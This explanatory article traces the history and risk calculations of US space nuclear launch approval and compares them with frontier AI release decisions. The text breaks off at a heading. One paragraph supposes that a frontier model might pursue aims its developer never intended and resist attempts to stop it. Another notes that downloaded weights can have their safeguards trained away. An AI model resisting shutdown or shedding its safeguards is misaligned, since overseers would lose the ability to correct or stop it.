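# Space nuclear launch approval as a model for frontier AI release decisions

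## How nuclear launches came to need special approval

Space nuclear launch approval is the procedure by which the United States government decides whether to launch a spacecraft that carries plutonium or a nuclear reactor. In addition to getting the usual permissions, the agency behind the launch must estimate in writing what an accident could do to the public. Other agencies review that estimate if the cargo is hazardous enough, and the head of an agency or the White House makes the decision. Officials developed the procedure over time from the early 1960s, partly in response to accidents. It has some relevance to artificial intelligence, because developers face a broadly similar decision whenever they consider releasing a powerful new model.

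### What the spacecraft carry

A space nuclear system is, roughly, either a radioisotope power system or a fission reactor. This definition comes from *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20), the August 2019 presidential memorandum that now governs these launches.

A radioisotope power system holds radioactive material, usually plutonium-238, which gives off heat as its atoms decay, without a chain reaction. In the common type, the radioisotope thermoelectric generator, thermocouples (pairs of joined materials that produce a voltage when one end is hotter than the other) turn the heat into electricity. The output falls slowly, by nearly 30 percent over 17 years according to *Reactors to Rockets* (2026), a survey of the field by the law firm Orrick. A smaller radioisotope device, about the size of a C-cell battery, supplies only heat, which keeps equipment warm. A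 reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction and can produce far more power, but the United States is known to have launched only one, in 1965 (Ambrose, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*, 2019).

Missions carry these systems where solar panels would not provide enough power. Sunlight weakens with distance from the Sun, the lunar night lasts about two weeks, and dust storms on Mars can cut off the light. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, still transmit from outside the solar system on plutonium power. Ambrose cites a 2015 count of 47 nuclear power systems on 31 American missions since 1961. Nearly three-quarters of the country's nuclear spacecraft flew before the 1980s, according to an estimate in *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* from the Center for Strategic and International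 Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

### How an accident could hurt people

A rocket can explode on or near the pad. A spacecraft can fall back before it reaches a lasting orbit, or reenter by mistake years later while swinging past Earth to pick up speed. The consequences of these accidents depend on the cargo.

Plutonium-238 is dangerous when someone swallows it or breathes it in. It cannot explode like a bomb, and the alpha particles it emits do not get through skin. Grains of plutonium oxide small enough to inhale can lodge in the lungs and irradiate the tissue around them for years, which raises the chance of cancer long afterwards. People near an accident might feel nothing that day. Wind and traffic can also stir up plutonium that has settled on the ground, so land may stay out of use until crews have cleaned it. A reactor's fresh uranium, by contrast, is only weakly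 radioactive. The serious hazard builds up once the reactor has run, because splitting uranium creates intensely radioactive products.

Two units recur in accounts of these accidents. The curie measures an amount of radioactive material (37 billion decays per second). The rem measures a dose to a person, weighted for biological harm; 100 rem equal 1 sievert, the international unit. Ambrose puts the average American's dose from natural background radiation at about 0.3 rem a year, and CSIS equates 5 to 25 rem with 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, or about 1 rem a scan. The highest figure in the NSPM-20 guidelines, 25 rem, is therefore about 80 years of background radiation. The calculated dose from inhaled plutonium includes the radiation that the particles will deliver over the following decades.

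The dose people receive, in rem, depends on the form and spread of the radioactive material as well as on how many curies are released. The same kilogram of plutonium can be harmless inside a sealed capsule, nearly undetectable when spread over a hemisphere, or dangerous as dust in one town. The early designers based their safety case on spreading it over a hemisphere.

### SNAP-9A and the idea of burning up

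The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both developed and regulated American nuclear technology, designed its first space generators to burn up if a launch failed. The heat of reentry would turn the plutonium metal into extremely fine particles at high altitude, which would spread too thinly to matter. According to Day's *Nuclear Transit*, the Navy's Transit navigation satellites even carried stabilizing fins to help them burn. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space*, a history from the 1980s, AEC safety officer Dix recalled that those in authority thought a high-altitude release was improbable. They expected that any release would add only a tiny amount to the plutonium that weapons tests had already put into the atmosphere.

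The AEC's own licensing division challenged the burn-up assumptions before the launches of SNAP-9A, a generator with ten times the plutonium of its predecessor. The Commission approved the launches anyway, and two satellites with SNAP-9A generators reached orbit in late 1963.

The third satellite's rocket failed to put it into orbit on 21 April 1964, and it fell back over the Southern Hemisphere with 17,000 curies of plutonium-238 aboard, about one kilogram. *Global Inventory and Distribution of Pu-238 from SNAP-9A* (Hardy, Krey and Volchok, 1972) traces what happened to the plutonium. The generator burned up completely at about 46 km. Balloons first picked up the debris four months later, in particles a few hundredths of a micrometre across, and by January 1965 it had reached the Northern Hemisphere. The AEC's attempts to measure the fallout continuously on the ground failed, so its scientists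 collected soil at 65 sites around the world in 1970 and 1971. They calculated from the samples that 13,400 curies had come down, give or take 2,200, about three-quarters of it in the Southern Hemisphere. Allowing for the uncertainty, that accounted for essentially the whole release.

The accident almost tripled the worldwide fallout of plutonium-238. Counting all types of plutonium, most of which came from weapons tests, *Space Solar Power Review* (1989) gives an increase of only about 4 percent. It also reports that studies in four countries found no measurable health effects. Those studies could rule out a large effect but not a small one, because a few extra cancers spread across the world's population and several decades would be impossible to distinguish from the ordinary number.

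In a narrow sense, the design had worked. The AEC told the press that the fuel had "burned up as expected", and one of the programme's managers later remembered such failures as "good tests". But officials had thought the failure improbable, and it had happened on the third of three launches.

### Nimbus, Apollo 13 and the idea of staying intact

The dilution argument also got weaker as the cargoes grew. NASA's Nimbus B-1 weather satellite was to carry two generators with 34,000 curies between them, which Dix described as an appreciable fraction of all the plutonium-238 in the atmosphere. No one could call that a tiny increment. The Idaho National Laboratory history records that the designers went through three ideas in quick succession:

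1. They replaced the plutonium metal with small spheres of plutonium oxide, 50 to 150 micrometres across. The capsule would burn up and the spheres would fall to earth, too large for anyone to inhale. Tests at NASA's Ames Research Center showed that the spheres broke into pieces that people could inhale.
2. They put the capsule inside a graphite block that would survive reentry, break open on hitting the ground and leave its contents in a small crater.
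3. They made the capsule itself from heat-resistant materials, so that it would survive both the reentry and the impact and a search team could pick it up whole.

The manufacturer had six months to produce the third design. Meanwhile, the first Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel (INSRP) argued over the mission in sessions that Dix called "bloody". The panel recommended approval late in 1967. Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, would not concur, because he judged the risk of exposing people to radiation to be greater than the risk from the accidents that ground reactors must be built to withstand. He did not recommend against the launch either, because he could not assess the mission's value. The president approved the launch in January 1968.

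On 18 May 1968, the rocket carrying the Nimbus B-1 satellite veered off course because someone had set a guidance gyroscope wrongly, and the range safety officer destroyed it about two minutes into the flight. The satellite's nuclear generators fell into the Santa Barbara Channel off California. A Navy search missed them, but a submersible found them in late September under about 90 metres of water. The fuel capsules were intact, and the AEC reused the plutonium. *Space Solar Power Review* counts this as verifying the new approach to reentry. That is generous, because the satellite had climbed only to about 30 km and never went through the heat of reentry. The accident tested the capsules against explosion, impact and seawater.

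The proper test came two years later, with Apollo 13. Each Apollo landing from the second onward was to leave instruments on the Moon powered by a plutonium generator; the one on Apollo 12 held about 45,000 curies. The fuel travelled in a graphite cask on the lunar module, which was not meant to return to Earth. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in April 1970, the crew used the lunar module as a lifeboat and cast it off before reentry. It broke up over the Pacific, and the cask sank into the Tonga Trench, about 6 km down. The pre-launch safety review had covered this kind of failure. Air samples over the impact area showed no added radiation, so the AEC concluded that the cask had survived. The evidence is indirect because nobody has recovered the cask.

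### Kosmos 954

The Soviet Union continued to rely on its satellites' reactors burning up on reentry. Kosmos 954, a surveillance satellite, reentered over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 after four months in orbit. That day the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa told Canadian officials that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on reentry. According to the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), reproduced in the Japanese space agency JAXA's collection of space law, all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally, and the debris made part of Canada's territory unfit for use.

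Debris lay across 124,000 square kilometres, but searchers recovered only about 0.1 percent of the power source, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Canadian government account. In a contemporary report, *RORSAT ENTERS IN CANADA*, the CIA estimated that there were 49 kg of uranium-235 aboard, but it was assuming a particular type of reactor. The same report explains that a partial burn-up is worse than a complete one because fuel dispersed at high altitude poses little danger to health, while fragments that reach the ground pose more. The most radioactive piece searchers found was a flake the size of a nickel, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light*.

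Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed C$6.04 million of it and settled for C$3 million. Several governments called for a ban on radioactive material in orbit. In November 1978 the United Nations authorized a working group on nuclear-powered satellites.

### The rules, from 1977 to the present

President Carter's directive on nuclear launches is dated 14 December 1977, six weeks before Kosmos 954 came down, so the satellite's fall did not prompt it. The directive grew out of reviews in the 1960s. The Defense Department and the AEC reviewed the first launches informally. For SNAP-9A they brought in NASA and, by January 1963, had a model charter for an interagency panel. They chose to form a new panel for each mission rather than keep a standing committee, partly because a standing committee that included members of the public would have had trouble handling secret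 information.

The 1977 directive made this arrangement the general procedure. A panel from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA evaluated the safety of each mission, and the sponsoring agency then asked for the president's approval through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The procedure lasted more than forty years, with small changes in 1995 and 1996. A White House official told Ambrose that reviews in recent decades had generally taken four to seven years and cost at least $40 million each, and that without any guidance on acceptable risk, analysts would "analyze and analyze until you run out of time".

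NSPM-20 replaced that procedure on 20 August 2019. It introduced numerical safety guidelines, sorted launches into three tiers so that only the most hazardous need White House approval, and called for a standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board (INSRB) in place of the panels. NSPM-20 is still in force. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which the White House issued in August, replaced a 2013 policy on launch services and did not change the rules for nuclear cargoes.

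Agencies are now under pressure to move faster. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told NASA to have a reactor for the Moon's surface ready to launch by 2030, and told agencies to look for ways to make safety analysis, environmental assessment and launch approval more efficient, for instance by accepting one another's analyses. NASA also plans to send a reactor-powered spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, toward Mars in 2028. In November NASA (2026) announced that the project had passed a major review and settled key elements of the design.

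Under NSPM-20, the agency sponsoring a government mission produces a Safety Analysis Report, its own full account of the mission's nuclear risk. If the mission falls in one of the two higher tiers, the INSRB reviews that analysis and gives its judgement in a Safety Evaluation Report. The head of the agency then decides whether to approve the launch or, in the top tier, asks the White House to decide. At the same time, the agency must comply with US environmental law, which for a major federal action requires an environmental impact statement, a public document that sets out effects and alternatives and is open to comment. Private companies instead apply to the Department of Transportation for a licence.

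### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains a very large neural network on text, images and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Releasing the model means making it available outside the developer, whether to selected partners, to paying users or to anyone who wants to download the weights.

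How far a developer can undo a release depends on which of these release methods it chooses. Partners and paying users normally reach the model through computers run by the developer or a contracted cloud company, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or cut off access. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone with suitable hardware can run them and remove the safeguards through further training, and nobody can recall the copies. In this respect, downloadable weights are more like the plutonium from SNAP-9A, which dispersed in the atmosphere, than the capsules recovered from the Santa Barbara Channel.

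Nearly all use of these models is harmless, but people fear a few kinds of severe harm. A model might give someone with little training the help they need to make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals, banks or power grids, faster than anyone could repair them. Or it might pursue aims its developer never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely each of these is.

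Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model resembles deciding whether to approve a nuclear launch. Any single release or launch will probably go without disaster, but a disaster could be very large. Somebody has to decide beforehand, from tests and calculations, and most of the people who would bear the harm have no part in the decision. Refusing also means losing a mission to Saturn, say, or a useful tool, and the people who study the danger are often poorly placed to judge the value of what would be lost. Price made this point about Nimbus in 1967, when he could neither concur in the launch nor recommend against it.

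## Calculating the risk of a launch

Launch approval starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the accidents that could happen, estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and combine the estimates. To estimate the risk of a release in the same way, an AI developer would need an equivalent for each step.

Mars 2020, the mission that put the rover Perseverance on Mars, is a good case because analysts calculated its risk twice and published both results. The Department of Energy supplies NASA's plutonium generators and has to quantify their risks. Sandia National Laboratories, a government engineering laboratory, did the calculations. Clayton, Bignell and colleagues published the first estimate, *Nuclear Risk Assessment for the Mars 2020 Mission Environmental Impact Statement* (2014), before NASA had settled on a rocket or a plutonium generator.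 Clayton, Wilkes and colleagues published the second, *Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020 Mission Environmental Impact* (2019), ten months before the launch. The second estimate of expected cancer deaths was 17 times the first. Both analyses followed much the same steps, and the figures below are from 2019 unless otherwise noted.

### The cargo

Perseverance's generator held 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide, or about 59,000 curies, roughly three and a half times the radioactivity of SNAP-9A. Its designers aimed to keep the fuel intact, an approach that goes back to Nimbus. They made the fuel into 32 ceramic pellets, which barely dissolve in water and tend to break into pieces too large to inhale. Each pellet sits in a shell of iridium, which melts at 2,443 °C. Two pellets share a graphite impact shell. Two impact shells, surrounded by carbon-fibre insulation, fill a rectangular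 graphite module that can survive reentry, and the generator contains a stack of eight modules.

### From a fault in the rocket to a threat to the generator

The same fault can be harmless or serious depending on when it happens, so the analysts divide the mission into phases:

- Prelaunch runs from the installation of the generator until the engines start.
- Early launch lasts until wreckage can no longer hit land near the pad, about 36 seconds into the flight for a similar Atlas V rocket.
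- Late launch ends at an altitude of about 30 km, above which a falling spacecraft would heat up on its way down.
- The suborbital phase ends when the rocket reaches orbit, after about 11 minutes.
- The orbital phase ends when the spacecraft separates from the rocket on its way to Mars.
- The long-term phase covers a spacecraft that misses Mars and hits Earth, possibly many years later.

Within each phase, the analysts start from the first sign of trouble, such as the rocket drifting off course, and trace events to the first moment when something could damage the generator. The outcome depends heavily on the destruct system. A safety officer can destroy a straying rocket by signal, and automatic systems destroy it if it begins to break up. The spacecraft then falls separately. If the officer reacts too slowly, the whole rocket can hit the ground in one piece with the generator aboard.

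A NASA contractor estimated the probabilities of these events from the flight record of similar rockets and from fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. For Mars 2020, the chance of an accident of any kind was about 1 in 80. The chance that the rocket would be destroyed at low altitude was about 1 in 600, and the chance that the whole rocket would hit the ground intact was about 1 in 900,000. Rockets fly often and sometimes fail, so the flight record provides direct evidence for the first number, but the last depends almost entirely on the fault trees.

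### Blast, impact and fire

The analysts next had to work out what each accident would do to the generator. They could draw on formal safety tests of the older type of generator flown on Galileo and Cassini, which covered blast, flying fragments, impact, heat and reentry. Perseverance's modules are a stronger version of the same design, with thicker walls and a graphite web between the two impact shells. To apply the test results to the new generator, the analysts compared the designs and used a computer model of how materials deform and break. Such a model can be checked against tests of components, but analysts have to rely on the model alone to work out what happens when a spacecraft lands on top of its own generator.

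The analysts estimated that the blast and fragments from a liquid propellant explosion would damage the generator without releasing any of its fuel. Hitting the ground is more dangerous. The shell that protects the rover on arrival at Mars would also hold the spacecraft together when the rocket broke up, so the spacecraft would fall in one piece. The generator would hit the ground, and then the parts of the spacecraft above would hit the generator. On steel or concrete, this can break open the iridium.

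Fire adds to the damage, and the type of propellant makes a large difference. A fireball of liquid propellant lasts 20 seconds at most, and in under a second it becomes too cool to vaporise much plutonium. Pieces of solid propellant from the boosters can burn on the ground for up to 250 seconds at up to 2,827 °C, which is hot enough to melt both the iridium and the plutonium fuel and to vaporise some of the fuel. A little vapour could seep out of even an undamaged module, because the graphite is slightly porous.

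A spacecraft that came back from orbit would break up, but the modules would survive the heat and reach the ground separately. The analysts expected no release if the modules hit water or soil, but thought one was possible if they hit rock.

### The source term

The source term is the amount and form of the radioactive material released, which in these assessments means the part that becomes airborne. The analysts estimated it by Monte Carlo simulation. They simulated each type of accident at least 100,000 times, varying conditions that nobody can know in advance, such as the speed and angle of impact, and recorded how often fuel escaped and how much.

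Sandia uses two groups of computer codes to calculate launch risk. The first simulates the accident and the generator and produces source terms. The second takes a source term and calculates where the material would go and how it would affect people and land. The analysts based the particle sizes, which matter as much as the quantity, on experiments with propellant fires and with fuelled capsules hitting hard surfaces. They treated the whole source term as airborne, although graphite and debris would probably trap much of it.

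### Weather, doses, cancers and land

Particles more than 100 micrometres across fall to the ground within a few metres. Smaller ones travel with the wind, so the analysts sampled the weather at the launch site in July and August over several recent years. They also accounted for how high a fire would lift the plume and where people live.

People then receive a dose by breathing the passing cloud and, over the next 50 years, by breathing dust that wind stirs up again, eating contaminated food and being near contaminated ground. The analysts calculated the dose to the most exposed person and the total dose to everyone, assuming nobody took shelter or left the area. They converted doses into cancer deaths using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) coefficients for each organ and each route into the body.

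The coefficients are based on the linear no-threshold model, in which half the dose carries half the chance of cancer, down to zero. The model is more a convention than a finding, because cancers from very small doses are too rare to detect, as they were after SNAP-9A. It affects the risk estimate a good deal, because it adds up tiny doses to millions of people. Under this model, about a third of the expected deaths from Mars 2020 would have occurred more than 100 km from the launch pad or elsewhere in the world.

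The analysts added up the area of land with contamination of at least 0.2 microcuries per square metre. The EPA once used that level to decide whether a site needed monitoring or cleaning, so reaching it does not mean land is uninhabitable.

### The formula

All these steps fit into one expression. Write *Aᵢ* for an accident in phase *i*, *R* for a release, and *C* for the consequence of interest, such as the dose to the most exposed person. The probability that the consequence exceeds some level *c* is

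$$P(C>c)=\sum_i P(A_i)\times P(R\mid A_i)\times P(C>c\mid R,A_i)$$

For each phase, the calculation multiplies the chance of an accident, the chance that such an accident releases fuel, and the chance that such a release does more than *c* worth of harm. The total probability is the sum of these products. They can be added because a rocket lost in one phase cannot be lost again in the next.

For Mars 2020, the published totals give an accident probability of 0.0125 and a probability of release given an accident of 0.0836. About 1.2 percent of releases would give somebody a dose of more than 5 rem. Multiplying the three gives the probability that the launch would expose somebody to a dose that high, which is 0.0000128, or about 1 in 78,000.

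Repeating the calculation for every value of *c* and plotting the results gives an exceedance curve, which slopes downwards because large consequences are less likely than small ones. Three points on the curve for dose appear below, with the NSPM-20 guidelines for comparison.

| Dose to the most exposed person | Calculated chance of exceeding it | Upper end of the 90% uncertainty interval | NSPM-20 guideline |
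|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 rem | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 rem | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 25 rem | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A curve like this gives more information than an average. The mean source term for Mars 2020 was 82 curies given an accident, but 979 curies given a release, because about 92 percent of accidents released nothing. Quoting either figure without its condition could badly mislead people. Neither mean describes the worst cases. For those, the analysts give the 99th percentile, which only 1 percent of simulated cases exceed. Among releases, it was 6,290 curies. If the whole rocket hit the ground intact, it rose to 20,200 curies, more than the entire cargo of SNAP-9A, and the 99th percentile for health effects was 130 cancer deaths. The calculated chance of something that bad was about 1 in 110 million.

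### Where the risk lies

Decision makers often want a single number. For each phase, the analysts multiply the probability of a release by the average number of cancer deaths it would cause, then add up the results. The table gives the result per million launches.

| Phase | Chance of an accident | Chance of release, given an accident | Mean release (curies) | Mean cancer deaths, given a release | Expected cancer deaths per million launches |
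|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelaunch | 1 in 9,600 | 60% | 52 | 0.20 | 12 |
| Early launch | 1 in 580 | 52% | 1,130 | 0.52 | 469 |
| Late launch | 1 in 400 | 0.1% | 80 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Suborbital | 1 in 150 | 0.1% | 371 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Orbital | 1 in 830 | 5.5% | 46 | 0.14 | 9.1 |
| Long-term | 1 in 7,000 | 6.0% | 49 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 80 | 8.4% | 979 | 0.47 | 493 |

The total is 493 deaths per million launches, or roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance that this launch would cause a fatal cancer. About 95 percent of the risk comes from early launch, a period of well under a minute when an accident would drop the spacecraft onto or near the pad among burning pieces of solid propellant.

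More than half of all accidents would happen in the suborbital phase, but they contribute almost nothing to the total risk because the spacecraft would nearly always come down in the Atlantic. The point where it would land crosses Africa in about ten seconds, so few accidents would drop it on land there.

The most exposed person would receive an average of 1.6 rem from a release after an orbital accident, compared with 0.2 rem after an early-launch accident, even though the orbital release would be 25 times smaller. This is probably because a module returning from orbit could land next to somebody, while the area around a launch pad is mostly empty. A limit on individual dose would therefore direct attention to different accidents than a limit on total deaths.

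### How the estimate changed between 2014 and 2019

The chance of an accident halved between the two assessments, but the chance of a release rose. The probabilities of release in the two environmental statements, as NASA's *Draft Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement (SEIS) for the Mars 2020 Mission* (2019) gives them, were 1 in 2,600 in 2014 and 1 in 960 in 2019. The expected number of cancer deaths is the product of four quantities, which shows where the change came from. (The deaths per curie are the published averages for deaths divided by those for curies released.)

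| | 2014 | 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 2.46% | 1.25% | 0.5 |
| Chance of release, given an accident | 1.56% | 8.36% | 5.4 |
| Mean release (curies) | 15.5 | 979 | 63 |
| Cancer deaths per curie released | 0.0049 | 0.00048 | 0.1 |
| Expected cancer deaths per million launches | 29 | 493 | 17 |

**The chance of an accident** fell mainly because NASA had chosen its rocket. In 2014 the analysts had to average two candidates, the Atlas V and the Delta IV Heavy, and they also used the Delta IV Heavy to represent the Falcon Heavy, which had never flown. By 2019 they could use the Atlas V alone. *Summary of the Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020* (Clayton, 2022), a set of slides for a conference talk, also credits further launches of similar rockets and more work on the fault trees. The probability of an accident in the long-term phase rose from 1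 in a million to 1 in 7,000, a factor of 143, but this hardly affected the total because that phase contributes so little.

**The chance of release** rose because the analysts revised their view of how well the generator would withstand an impact. In 2014 Clayton and colleagues wrote that a spacecraft hitting the ground "occasionally" causes a release, and estimated the chance of release in an early-launch accident at under 3 percent. The 2019 estimate was 52 percent. New tests had improved the analysts' understanding of how iridium behaves on impact, and reviewers on the interagency panels for this mission and its predecessor, the Mars Science Laboratory of 2011, had recommended changes to the models.

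The mean release grew the most, and NASA lists several causes. Analysts now expected fragments of solid propellant to fly faster and farther, partly because they included the force of the exploding first stage, which an earlier analysis had left out. They had new models of blast and propellant fires, based on several years of tests. A new tower for astronauts at the launch pad changed where debris might land. The analysts also learned from the loss of an Antares rocket in October 2014, nine months after the first assessment. Some changes, such as a lower maximum flame temperature, tended to reduce the estimate. The published comparison gives only the combined effect.

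Part of the increase may come from a different definition of the source term. The 2014 source term counted only particles up to 100 micrometres across. The 2019 assessment describes its whole source term as airborne and does not state the same cut-off. If it also counted larger particles, which do little harm, the estimated release would rise by more than the estimated damage.

**The deaths per curie** fell by a factor of ten, which offset much of the increase. In 2014 the analysts had applied a single set of multipliers to every accident, deliberately set high at one standard deviation above the average. In 2019 they simulated the dispersal, using detailed weather data and a particle-tracking model from the American and Australian weather services. They also replaced one general cancer coefficient with separate ones for different organs, chosen for plutonium-238, which cut the estimated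 number of cancers per rem of collective dose to about a quarter.

### What the stated uncertainty missed

The analysts did no uncertainty analysis of their own in 2014. They borrowed a figure from earlier missions and said that the true risk could be 25 times higher or lower than the estimate, with a 5 percent chance of lying beyond either end. The logic behind a figure like this is simple. If four quantities are multiplied together, and each is uncertain by some factor *k* in either direction, the uncertainties combine as

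$$\ln k_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2+(\ln k_2)^2+(\ln k_3)^2+(\ln k_4)^2}$$

For example, if four quantities are each uncertain by a factor of 5, the total uncertainty is a factor of 25. This is much less than 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 because errors in different directions partly cancel. This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent.

Clayton's conference paper compares six measures of risk. Three rose by more than the factor of 25: the risk of dose to the most exposed person (53-fold), of collective dose (66-fold) and of contaminated land (98-fold). Expected cancer deaths (17-fold) and the cancer risk to the most exposed person (14-fold) rose by less, and the risk to cropland did not change. The three failures are closer to one, since all of them follow from the larger source term. Even so, the range should contain the true value nine times in ten, and for these three measures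 it did not contain the next estimate by the same laboratory using the same method.

The estimated chance of a launch accident changed least, although the 2014 analysts had assumed that it would account for most of the uncertainty, as it had on earlier missions. The estimates of how often the generator would break and how much it would release changed much more. Both relied on the same models of impact and fire, so when the models changed, the estimates moved together and their errors did not cancel.

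The 2019 assessment gives a much narrower uncertainty range. Its 90 percent interval for expected cancer deaths runs from 217 to 1,240 per million launches, or from a little under half the estimate to about two and a half times it. The analysts again attribute most of the uncertainty to the accident probabilities. Some narrowing is reasonable because the models had improved. But an interval of this kind mostly reflects doubt about the models' inputs, and it probably allows too little for the chance that a model will have to be replaced, as had just happened. The successful launch on 30 July 2020 did not show which estimate was better, since under either one a launch would very probably have released no radioactive material.

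### Why the launch still met the guidelines

Mars 2020 still met all three NSPM-20 guidelines after the increase, even at the upper ends of its uncertainty intervals. The guidelines limit the chance that any one person receives a large dose, and in about seven out of ten simulated releases, nobody would have received more than 0.025 rem, about a month of natural background radiation. The calculation was also conservative, because it counted workers and spectators as members of the public and assumed that nobody took shelter.

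However, the margin was not very large. At 5 rem, the calculated probability was about an eighth of the guideline, and the upper end of the interval was about half of it. Another upward revision of only tenfold would have put the estimate above the guideline. The estimated risk to the most exposed person had risen 53-fold in five years, so someone could reasonably want a larger margin.

The new figures also may not have been able to change much. NASA had approved the mission in January 2015, based on the 2014 estimate. By the time the second estimate appeared, NASA had designed the rover around the plutonium generator, chosen a landing site where a solar-powered rover could not work all year, and started fuelling the generator. It called these commitments irrevocable. The only alternative left in the 2019 statement was to cancel the mission. According to NASA's *NEPA* page for Mars 2020,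 the agency finished the revised statement in January 2020 and on 5 March, less than five months before the launch, confirmed its decision to go ahead.

### What designers get from the calculation

A calculation whose result can change by a factor of 17 is a weak basis for saying that a launch is safe enough, unless the result is far below the limit. It can still help the people who design the mission. Clayton says the first aim of the work is to find the main sources of risk so they can be reduced, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Space Nuclear Systems Launch Safety* also mentions design refinements as one of its purposes.

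For example, analysts can compare the release if the safety officer destroys a failing rocket with the release if the rocket hits the ground whole. When there is a release, it averages 1,090 curies in the first case and 6,540 in the second. This is a strong argument for a fast and reliable destruct system, even if both figures are several times too high.

Designers can also use risk estimates to compare power sources. In 2014 Clayton and colleagues estimated that a solar-powered rover with up to 80 small plutonium heaters would cause about 1.3 expected cancer deaths per million launches, compared with 29 for the generator. Both estimates were based on the same accident probabilities and the same multipliers for harm, so errors in those inputs would largely cancel out. Errors in predicting the effects of impact might not cancel out, because the heaters have a different metal shell and would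 usually fail in a different way. NASA had dropped the solar options by 2019, so nobody published a new comparison with the improved models.

The two Mars 2020 assessments allow a rough check on whether the ranking of dangers is more stable than the total. Destruction of the rocket at low altitude remained the largest danger, accounting for 76 percent of expected cancer deaths in the 2014 assessment and 81 percent in the 2019 one. The order of the smaller dangers changed, with suborbital accidents falling from about 10 percent of the total to less than 1 percent. The most likely time for a release also moved from the orbital phase to early launch. A designer using the 2014 figures would have chosen the right accident to work on first, but could have gone wrong by using them to rule out the smaller dangers or to plan only for the most likely kind of release.

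## When launch risk estimates were wrong or disputed

Before Mars 2020, two official risk estimates for nuclear missions drew much sharper disagreement. NASA put the chance of a Space Shuttle booster failing at 1 in 100,000. The nuclear safety panel disagreed, and within weeks a booster failed and killed seven people. In the 1990s, critics attacked NASA's estimate of how many people would die if the Cassini probe fell into Earth's atmosphere. Cassini passed Earth safely, so that estimate was never tested.

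### The Shuttle's boosters

NASA planned to launch two plutonium-powered probes, Galileo and Ulysses, from Shuttles in May 1986. The Energy Department estimated that, in the worst case, an explosion on the pad could contaminate 386 square miles (1,000 square kilometres) and cause 43 cancer deaths over 50 years. Congressman Edward Markey made public the documents containing these figures in March 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo*. The department considered a cancer death from the plutonium 20 times less likely than death by lightning.

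That comparison depended partly on how often Shuttles would explode, most likely because one of the two solid-fuel boosters failed. NASA had mostly avoided probabilistic risk assessment for the Shuttle. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) describes three studies that went ahead only because Galileo carried plutonium. The first found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgement. The Air Force criticised the study for "arbitrary assignment of risk levels" and thought the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which managed the Shuttle, did its own analysis and used 1 in 100,000.

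*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains how the lowest number got into the calculations. NASA required its analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data, alongside the limited flight record. The experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the system. Using such inputs, the early studies estimated that NASA would lose a Shuttle and its crew about once in several thousand flights.

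The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel for the two missions did not accept the experts' figure. Its three co-chairmen told a House hearing in March 1986 that they had estimated the chance of booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on an analysis of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. They had raised the difference with NASA several times. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* quotes one of them as saying they "couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to agree.

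Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had also studied the plutonium risk. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. The physicist Richard Feynman used Ullian's work while serving on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman took into account that new rockets fail more often than mature ones. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

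| Who made the estimate | Basis | Chance of booster failure |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson Space Center | Engineering judgement | 1 in 100,000 |
| First Galileo study, after NASA's adjustment | Engineering judgement in place of a record of about 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear safety panel | Analysis of 1,903 solid-rocket launches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Air Force | The boosters' track record | About 1 in 100 |
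| Feynman, from Ullian's count | Nearly 2,900 rocket flights, with credit for maturity and care | 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 |

Some of these figures are per booster and others are per flight. Each flight has two boosters, so this changes an estimate by a factor of about two, which is small given that the table's estimates span a factor of 2,000. The panel's own figure of 1 in 1,000 was probably too low. At that rate, 1,903 launches would produce about two failures, but Ullian had found 121 in a record only about 1.5 times as long.

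### Why NASA distrusted the record

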